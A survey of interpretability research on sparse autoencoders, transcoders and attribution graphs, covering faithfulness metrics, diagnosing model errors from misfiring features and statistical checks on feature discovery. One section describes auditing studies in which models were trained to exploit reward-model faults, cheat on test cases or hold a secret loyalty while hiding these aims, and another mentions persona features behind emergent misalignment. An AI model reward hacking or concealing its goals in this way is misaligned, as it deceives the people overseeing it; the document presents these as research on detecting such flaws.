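*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two less strict scores, which keep the error nodes and measure how much they matter. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the prompt's tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. Replacement is the share of paths from the prompt to the answer that run entirely through features.

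Replacement is stricter than completeness, because a path with even one error no longer counts as error-free. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are. But only 64% of the influence remains free of errors over two steps (0.8²), and 41% over four.

On one prompt, the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement score dropped much more, probably because paths are longer when features can't write to several layers. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

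Pruning also lowers the scores if the removed nodes count as errors. Reducing one graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. The smaller graph is far easier to read but accounts for much less of the computation.

The completeness and replacement scores don't depend on the labels, so a feature with a false label counts as much as one with a correct label. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better scores either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* compares three SAEs, and the one with the highest completeness and replacement scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error per token than the standard SAE.

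Interventions test whether the graph's links predict effects in the original model. Over 20 prompts, *Circuit Tracing* compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Part of that agreement may be nearly automatic. With attention fixed, one feature acts directly on another through the same weights in the original model as in the graph, so ablating the first is almost bound to change the second as predicted. A stronger test is whether the graph also predicts effects further along the chain.

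Those effects were harder to predict. The researchers compared the effects of the same change in the original 18-layer model and in the rebuilt one. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The mismatch grew with every further layer and was worse for the size of the effects than for their direction. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test.

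### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can copy a layer's output perfectly and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a tiny model that turns each of its inputs into its absolute value. It uses two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. A transcoder trained on varied data recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the model treats it like any other. The feature does the work of three others, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

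For example, suppose this feature has the strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On (0.7, 1, 1) the model gives (0.7, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). A graph for the repeated input, (1, 1, 1), would link each output to all three inputs, although each depends on only one. The graph would also have no error nodes, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be perfect.

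In work he describes as very preliminary, Olah removed most of the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the model does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the same kind of response in real language models. For a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity to the original layer was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Olah would not expect a perfect match, because superposition adds responses that a good transcoder need not copy, but 0.3 is low enough that the transcoder may be using a different mechanism.

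Cross-layer transcoders can also reproduce a network's outputs while misrepresenting the steps that produce them. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network by hand that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

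The training objective encourages this shortcut. A new feature in a later layer incurs its own full sparsity penalty, but an early feature can write to extra layers with a smaller increase. Its penalty at most roughly doubles if it writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one. However, the network had only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical for most of what a language model does.

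The evidence from language models is less clear. Gemma-2-2B predicts the word "sell" at one point in the MIT licence, a standard software licence. In a graph from per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words about selling. A graph from a cross-layer transcoder looks like pure memorisation. When Lange and colleagues suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same intervention changed the verb forms in a licence they had made up. These results favour the first graph. They accept that they cannot be certain, because nobody knows the model's true computation, and one reader objected that the cross-layer transcoder might have missed a feature in this case.

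The Dallas graph came from a cross-layer transcoder. If these transcoders do tend to skip steps, the "Texas" step is relatively trustworthy because it appeared despite that bias. The direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" are more doubtful, since the transcoder could have produced them by skipping a step.

### Graphs as hypotheses

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, as they did in the Dallas example. They give most weight to effects on the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder.

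For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rough size of the sum, but it did not reliably predict the exact answer after an intervention.

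Most of these tests are coarser than the graphs, because the researchers usually change whole groups of features at once. They also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they often have to push features well below zero. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B by multiplying the "Texas" features by −4 and setting the "California" features to ten times their original strength. The top answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. This result in a second model is encouraging, though it took very strong edits.

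Testing also cannot recover a part of the mechanism that is in an error node or a suppressed feature, because no one forms a hypothesis about it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the cases they published are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of the computation. A graph that has passed its tests can be good evidence about its own prompt, but the published successes are a poor guide to how well the method will work on a new prompt. The researchers also warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

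### Tracing the model's own neurons

Another response is to build the graph from neurons instead of transcoder features. Neurons are part of the model, so a graph of all the neurons has no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that neurons have too many meanings and that too many of them take part in any answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that too many take part in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP layer, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed. Using each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method reduced them further.

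They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose verbs such as "is" or "are" to match a subject. Setting all but about 200 neurons to their average activation left the model's preference for the right verb almost intact, and setting only those 200 to their average nearly removed it. They use the second test to measure completeness, with 0 as the best score, so their figures are not comparable with the completeness scores above. They also found small groups of neurons for the steps from a city to its state to that state's capital, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. The verb task uses four simple sentence patterns, and more complex behaviour may involve many more neurons.

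*Circuit Tracing* found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all its measures. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer, the model's predictions also suffered badly. But after they trained a single linear correction to the neurons' combined output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those from transcoders, even though the reconstruction was still worse. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's behaviour.

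They also found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both their input and output directions. In the later layers of most of the 13 transcoders they examined, these features produced about half or more of all feature activity. These features also accounted for nearly all of the 0.3 similarity in Gemma 3 4B. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

Keeping only the most active neurons brings reconstruction errors back, and at practical sizes the resulting graphs had lower replacement scores than those from Gemma Scope transcoders. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mix several meanings. Switching to neurons therefore removes dictionary errors but increases label errors. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active that each had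 several meanings, and none was specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons matched the colour more cleanly, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model represents such features.

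## Using misfiring features to find out why a model went wrong

When a feature fires where its concept is absent, the misfire usually counts against the feature. But if the model also makes a mistake on that input, the misfire may show where the mistake came from. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma. A "Texas" feature fires, and the model answers "Austin". A model that had placed Tulsa in Texas would give this answer, so the feature may accurately show the model's error about Tulsa.

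### When a misfire is a clue

What a misfire suggests depends on what the model does next:

| | Model errs as if the concept were present | Model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Feature misfires | The misfire may explain the mistake | Suspect the dictionary, the label or a feature with no effect on this answer |
| Feature stays silent | Look for another cause, or for a state that the dictionary misses | Nothing to explain |

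If the model correctly answers "Oklahoma City" while the "Texas" feature fires, the directions for the two states may overlap. Or the feature may track the southern plains in general, in which case its label is too narrow. The model could also have confused the states and reached the right answer in some other way, but its behaviour gives no evidence of this.

The mistake also has to be one that the concept would produce. Placing Tulsa in Texas would not explain the wrong answer "Denver", for example. Even a good match can be a coincidence. In the million-feature dictionary that Tian and colleagues examined, about 107 features are active on a typical token, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces about 2,000 firings. If only 1% of these are misfires, a researcher has about 20 to choose from, and one of them may well seem to explain the mistake.

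A researcher can test such a story in five steps:

1. Find a prompt that closely resembles the failed one but that the model handles correctly.
2. Compare the features on the two prompts, and look for one that misfires only on the failed prompt and would account for the mistake.
3. Suppress this feature on the failed prompt to see whether the mistake disappears, and activate it on the other prompt to see whether the mistake appears there.
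4. Repeat the edits with other features at the same strength, and check that the original edit does not spoil answers that were right.
5. Predict which new prompts will cause the same mistake, and run the unmodified model on them.

The last step avoids the problems of intervention because it doesn't change the model. In the Tulsa example, the researcher could collect many towns near the Texas border and note where the "Texas" feature misfires. If the diagnosis is right, the model should answer "Austin" more often for the towns where the feature misfires than for similar towns where it is inactive.

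### Why Claude named a paper that Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues followed much of this procedure when they investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. They began with an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Text that begins this way usually goes on to name a sport, so a model trained to continue text will guess one. When they asked the model the same question as a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Developers train assistants to avoid guessing, and the researchers wanted to know which features produce this behaviour.

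In the attribution graph for the assistant's reply, sports features promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that fire on nearly any chat prompt activate this group, which suggests that the model declines to answer by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen the group further.

For the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These weakened or turned off the "can't answer" features, and the model output "Basketball".

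The researchers then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their own team. The model declined, and none of the "known answer" features was active. On the same question about Karpathy, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues changed the "known answer" features in all four cases:

| Person | Normal response | Change to the "known answer" features | New response |
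|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Suppressed | Sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Batkin | Declines | Activated | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Josh Batson | Declines | Activated | Makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Suppressed | Eventually declines |

The Batson and Karpathy prompts are useful to compare because they differ only in the name. Activating the features on the Batson prompt produces the kind of mistake that suppressing them removes on the Karpathy prompt, and the effect on the Batson prompt grows with the strength of the edit.

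Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, although it should have been if those features promote declining. The researchers also had to use edits that were large compared with the features' ordinary strength, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A large edit to a model's features can correct a mistake that those features did little to cause. Suppose the "can't answer" group falls 3 points short of producing a refusal on the Karpathy prompt, and the "known answer" features account for only 1 of those points. Setting these features to zero returns that point, but the model still names a paper. Setting them to −2 times their original strength returns all 3 points, and the model declines. The features can then control the decision, but the other 2 points of the shortfall have other causes. To show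 that the features' ordinary activity made the difference, a researcher would need to get the refusal by setting them to zero.

The case study also lacks the last two steps. It reports no comparison with other features at the same strength and no prediction about false citations for other people. If the model uses a familiar name as a sign that it can answer, false citations should be most common for researchers who are famous for something other than their papers. Relabelling the features "familiar name" would not change this prediction, because the model would still decline less often when the name is familiar.

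### Entity recognition in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models, using many more examples. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then gave every SAE feature a score:

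score = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

For a feature labeled "known entity", this score is its sensitivity minus its false-firing rate. Swapping the two shares gives the score for "unknown entity". The researchers scored each feature separately on the four types of entity and ranked it by its lowest score, so a feature that worked only for films could not come first. The best "known entity" feature fires on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown entity" feature fires on "20 Angry Men", which is not a film. The "unknown entity" features also fired more often on 283 song titles that came out after the models' training data ended.

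The interventions used the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, while strengthening the "known entity" feature made it decline only slightly less often. Ferrando and colleagues also removed the "unknown entity" direction from the outputs of all the model's layers, which made it decline far less often. The results were similar but weaker for a larger Gemma model and for Llama 3.1 8B.

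The steering was strong here too, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, their sum is √5, or about 2.24, times as long as the original activation, and its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.45. The researchers therefore ran the same edit with ten random features as a baseline. The result from removing the direction is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses it when declining, because removal adds nothing to the activation.

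Certain attention heads fetch facts about an entity, and they attend to its name more when the entity is known. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown entity" feature on a known name, these heads attended to the name less. The feature may therefore interfere with recall as well as making the model more likely to decline to answer.

Another of their results fits the lower left of the table of misfires. Among the questions that the model answered, they looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one fires on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as "for reasons unknown". If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, this feature is more active on the wrong one about 73% of the time. The model thus often contains a sign that it doesn't know, and answers anyway. In those cases, the misfire of a "known answer" feature may explain only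 part of the error, and we would also need to explain why the sign of uncertainty had too little effect.

Together, the two studies make it likely that recognising a name affects whether several language models decline to answer. Neither study establishes how many of the false statements models make in ordinary use come from this kind of misfire.

### A repair that made the answers worse

If these features control when a model declines to answer, adjusting them might improve its calibration, so that it declines exactly the questions it can't answer. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML workshop, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. One SAE feature distinguished known from unknown entities fairly well, but steering with it did not improve calibration. Ablating 200 features at once had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than that of ablating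 200 random ones.

By the usual standards this was a success, since the edit had passed the control that many studies omit. Vicentino then had the language model Claude check whether the answers were correct. For known entities, the results were as follows:

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 62% | 77% |
| Right answers | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The model answered more often about entities that counted as known, but every additional answer was wrong and the right answers disappeared. Counting answers alone would have made the edit look like an improvement. The comparison with random features showed that these 200 features had a special effect, but it could not show that the effect was the desired one. The model started with only 8% right answers on these entities, so the test is a poor guide to how much the same edit would harm a model that usually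 answers correctly. It does show why the fourth step of the procedure includes answers that were right before the edit.

Adjusting features that predict mistakes may not fix those mistakes without doing much damage. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and two small Gemma 3 models. Some features are more active when the model is about to choose wrongly, but they may be responding to the layout of the question. For example, a feature that fires whenever the correct answer is option A will predict mistakes if the model tends to avoid A.

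To remove such features, the researchers varied the layout and order of the options and measured how much each feature's activity depended on them. They also checked for links to the topic and length of the text. When they applied the same checks to the features selected by an existing method for detecting hallucinations, 95.5% failed. Their own interventions used 55 features that had passed.

Changing these features one at a time within the question or the answer options moved the model's preferences more than changing random features did. It corrected only 0.189% of wrong choices (about one in 500), compared with 0.058% for random features. In all, the edits corrected 35 wrong choices and made 36 right ones wrong.

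This means that if a feature is more active on wrong answers, that is very weak evidence that it causes them. It does not refute diagnoses like the one for Karpathy, however. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected features that correlate with mistakes in general, and we can't tell from such a feature which wrong answer the model should give. With a "Texas" feature that misfires on Tulsa, we can make a much more specific prediction.

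### How well other diagnoses have held up

In an early example, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. They found neurons that respond to a concept whether it appears in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written word. This suggested that a written word could make CLIP misclassify an object. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They studied neurons instead of learned features, but the same reasoning applies. The diagnosis passed the fifth step because it led to new mistakes in an unmodified model. The misclassification alone does not show that a particular neuron was responsible, since many parts of the model may respond to text.

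In 2024, the research lab Transluce investigated why Llama 3.1 8B said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Its tool for inspecting neurons pointed to groups of neurons associated with Bible verses and with dates such as September 11. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so these concepts would produce this mistake. When the researchers switched the neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

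However, software versions follow the same order, and so does anything else that treats the digits after the point as a whole number. The model may have a general habit of reading numbers this way, and switching off the Bible neurons could interfere with that habit even if it didn't come from the Bible. Asking the model to compare 9.85 with 9.9 would help to separate the explanations. No month has 85 days, and hardly any chapter of the Bible has 85 verses, so if the model relies on verses and dates, it should make the mistake less often with these numbers.

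A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice, sometimes starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared how active SAE features were before and after such training. One feature that had become more active usually fires on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them.

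A harmless question contains no such character, so this feature misfires if we judge it by the text alone. But it may describe the model's state quite accurately, because the model answers as such a character might. This diagnosis is better tested than the one for Karpathy because the interventions worked in both directions and on many questions. They show that the feature strongly influences the failure, although other features could also contribute.

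A proposed explanation of hallucinations in general has weaker support. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Noise to Narrative* that models impose familiar concepts on unclear input. When they shuffled the words of ordinary texts, up to 81 more features than usual became active in one layer of a small language model. They take this as a sign that the model imposes concepts on the shuffled text. But an SAE trained to rebuild activations from ordinary text may also need more features to rebuild unusual ones, in which case the extra firings would be dictionary errors.

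To connect such firings to mistakes, the researchers had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles and used another model to score each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). Features active on the article predicted part of the variation in these scores. When they set the ten most predictive features to zero, the average score in the worst quarter of cases fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

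That is a substantial improvement, but two other things could have contributed to it. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which also deletes everything the SAE had failed to capture. They also measured the change only on the worst summaries, whose scores had little room to rise, so almost any edit that changed the wording might lower their average. Setting ten random features to zero in the same way would show how much of the drop these two effects explain, but the main results do not include this comparison.

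### Blind tests with planted flaws

In all these cases, the researchers chose which mistakes to explain and which explanations to publish. A blind test is harder because the investigators must find a flaw that someone else planted, without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues prepared a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for such a test. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers wrote documents about 52 invented faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these faults. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. It had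 also learned not to admit this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model. The table gives the working time each team needed to discover that the model knew about the invented faults:

| Team | Access | Found it? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Yes | 10 |
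| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

Both teams with features succeeded, but so did the team that had the training data and no features. The difference in hours is little evidence of whether the features helped, because Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. The organisers split them after one member found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the other members were awake. Team 4 lacked both the features and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered.

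The fast solver gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the active features. One of them fires on texts about faults in reward models, and those texts led the solver to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for passages similar to that sentence would also have found them, since one of the documents came 20th in the results. The search does not use the model, so the solver's success is not evidence that features can uncover what a model hides.

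Later tests of a different feature, which also fires on texts about faults in reward models, are more impressive. The feature was among the 20 most active of a million on a reply about wedding rings in which the model needlessly mentioned the atomic number of gold. It was also active on 96% of a sample of ordinary chat prompts, at the point where the assistant's reply begins. These texts don't mention reward models, so the feature is misfiring if its label is right. A search for similar passages usually fails on such examples. The misfires make sense if the model's hidden aim is active whenever it writes a reply.

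The causal evidence was less clear. When Marks and colleagues steered with features for reward-model faults, the effect on the odd behaviours was large, but strengthening a feature often made the behaviour less likely rather than more, which they could not explain. The features were good pointers to the planted flaw, but these results do not show how they contributed to the behaviour. The researchers also already knew what the flaw was when they ran this later analysis, and they say they would need more blind tests to judge how useful such tools are in practice.

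Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests repeatable in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

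The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, another language model writes many openings, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. SAEs helped little with any type of model tested.

The features did help in individual cases. For one of the models that criticise proposed laws on AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without features and in 8 of 16 with them, because features about AI governance led it to ask about regulation. The best tools that only prompt the model found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. Another model cheats on programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. Features about the format of programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and did not find the cheating.

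Part of the problem is that the agent did not turn a useful clue into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same features. The features also came from 50 general prompts, so they may include no misfires related to a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

### Reading activations as text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that needs no dictionary of features. It trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. Like an SAE, the system learns to compress activations and restore them, but the compressed form is ordinary text. Nobody has to label features afterwards, and the description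 can express things that a fixed dictionary has no entry for.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports another test on the model with the reward-model aim, in which the investigator had no access to the training data that had planted the flaw. The investigator found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools, including SAEs trained on general text. These rates are not comparable with those of the human teams, who had the training data and therefore a much easier task.

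Descriptions can be wrong in the same way as features. One description wrongly included a phrase about wearing a white jacket as part of the text. Anthropic recommends looking for themes that recur across descriptions and checking them by other means. Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires hundreds of tokens.

An invented detail, such as a jacket, is easy to check against the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to detect. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The post calls this implausible rather than false, because the model could conceivably have represented dogs while reading the recipe. A "dog" feature that fired on the recipe would raise the same doubt. To settle it in either case, a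 researcher would have to find out whether the model goes on to behave as if dogs were involved.

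## Whether features beat chance and simpler methods

A researcher who searches a dictionary for a feature that explains some behaviour has thousands of candidates, so one can look convincing by chance. Correcting for the number of candidates solves only part of the problem, because features can also score well when the network was never trained or when much of the dictionary is random, and separate training runs produce partly different features. Even features that pass these checks often do worse than simpler tools at detecting or controlling a concept researchers can already name.

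### How many features pass by luck

Suppose a researcher tests each of a dictionary's 16,384 features for a difference in activity between prompts that a model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. Even if none of the features has anything to do with the mistakes, about 819 of them will pass by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher would naturally look at the strongest of these, and could probably think of a plausible explanation for some of them.

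The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, which keeps the chance that any unrelated feature passes to at most 5%. But real effects also become harder to detect, because a difference now has to be about 4.7 times its standard error instead of 2. Detecting an effect of the same size therefore takes nearly six times as many prompts.

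A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of unrelated features among those that pass. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) used it to choose among 16,384 features of a protein model. The researchers set the rate at 0.1% and also dropped features that showed only a small difference or fired in fewer than 5% of the relevant sequences. A stricter correction makes sense when even a few false discoveries would be a problem. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for GPT-2 features linked to failures at completing a sentence with the right name. It used a refined version of Bonferroni for its 24,576 tests because the researchers then interpreted every passing feature by hand.

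Features often rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by pairing each feature with a fake copy. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features but add no information about the answer. A classifier receives both, and a real feature passes only if the classifier relies on it much more than on its copy. The number of copies that beat their real features by the same margin indicates how many real features passed by luck. For the sentiment of film reviews, 129 of the 512 most active features in a small Pythia model passed, with the false discovery rate (the expected share of passing features that passed by luck) capped at 10%.

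A real effect can be too weak to pass, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. The 10% is also only approximate, because the copies are generated as if activity followed a bell curve, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero.

These corrections account for chance but not for confounding. If the prompts a model gets wrong are also longer, features that track length will pass any threshold, and more data will make them pass more easily.

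### Fresh data and early stopping

A simple way to guard against luck is to search all 16,384 features on half of the prompts, then test only the best 20 on the other half. The corrected threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025 instead of 0.000003. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each effect, because the top features in the first half probably ranked high partly by chance. Guo and colleagues tested features on prompts they had not used for selection, and found that features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects than those chosen by correlation or by probes.

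*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split its data into three parts, for training SAEs, labelling features and testing the labels. It labelled each feature of some small Pythia models with the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature fired. The token had to be more than four times as common there as elsewhere, and none of the 16 fake features it tried met this standard.

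They then ablated the real features on the third part of the data. For 45% of them, the model's predictions of the labelled token worsened clearly more than its other predictions. This was true of only 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Chance would produce about 2.5% at their threshold, so it explains very little of the 45%. Some of the other 55% may have had effects too small to detect. Still, a test that rejected every fake feature accepted many labels that the ablations did not support.

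Researchers are also more likely to mistake luck for a real effect if they check their results as they come in and stop once the results look significant. Suppose someone tests an ablation that has no effect, checks after every 100 prompts, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Within ten checks, the ablation will appear to work about 19% of the time.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes margins of error that stay valid however often the researcher looks. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, a standard margin around the average of n tests is

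√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. This works if the researcher fixes n in advance. To allow stopping at any time, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), because these smaller chances add up to δ over all possible values of n. After 1,000 tests, the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.095. Dividing δ by 16,384 as well, to cover a whole dictionary, widens it only to 0.118.

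A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 circuits and small image networks. The experiments didn't include SAE features, but the method only requires a score with fixed limits, so researchers could apply it to features too.

### Networks that never learned anything

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the number of tests, found apparent brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking for similar false findings in neural networks by repeating the analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. If researchers find as much there, the original finding is not evidence of anything the network learned.

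In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on activations from both the random and the trained networks. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and used the labels to predict which tokens each feature fires on. In the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained one. The SAEs also often reconstructed activations from random and trained networks about equally well.

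As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model new random noise in place of every token, so that repeated words no longer produced the same input. The label scores fell almost to chance. Labelling therefore needs some regularity, but a random network can supply it, because it still gives each token its own pattern of activity. A feature can learn to fire only on "the", for example. The label "the word 'the'" is then correct, and they accept that the SAE may be describing the random network faithfully. However, a high label score doesn't show that the model learned the feature in training.

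Other measures did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than those in early layers, as you would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The label scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models than in larger ones.

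### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the dictionary. In one version, the features' directions stayed random, and training determined only when each feature fires. In another, the encoder's directions stayed random, and training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In a third, each feature's direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at least 0.8. The table gives averages over three runs for one SAE design and one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

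| | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Labels scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose directions were near random. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

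Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random versions match trained SAEs is too strong. They compare the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each measure, and no single version matches it on all of them. Over three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The detection scores are still surprisingly close, partly because the test picks the most predictive of 73,728 features, and among that many some random ones will do fairly well.

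The editing scores are less impressive than they look because an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Each score is the average of how often an edit changes the intended fact, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often it leaves other facts alone, which would be 1. The random directions scored 0.55, hardly better than no edit. In the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly have distinguished good features from bad ones there.

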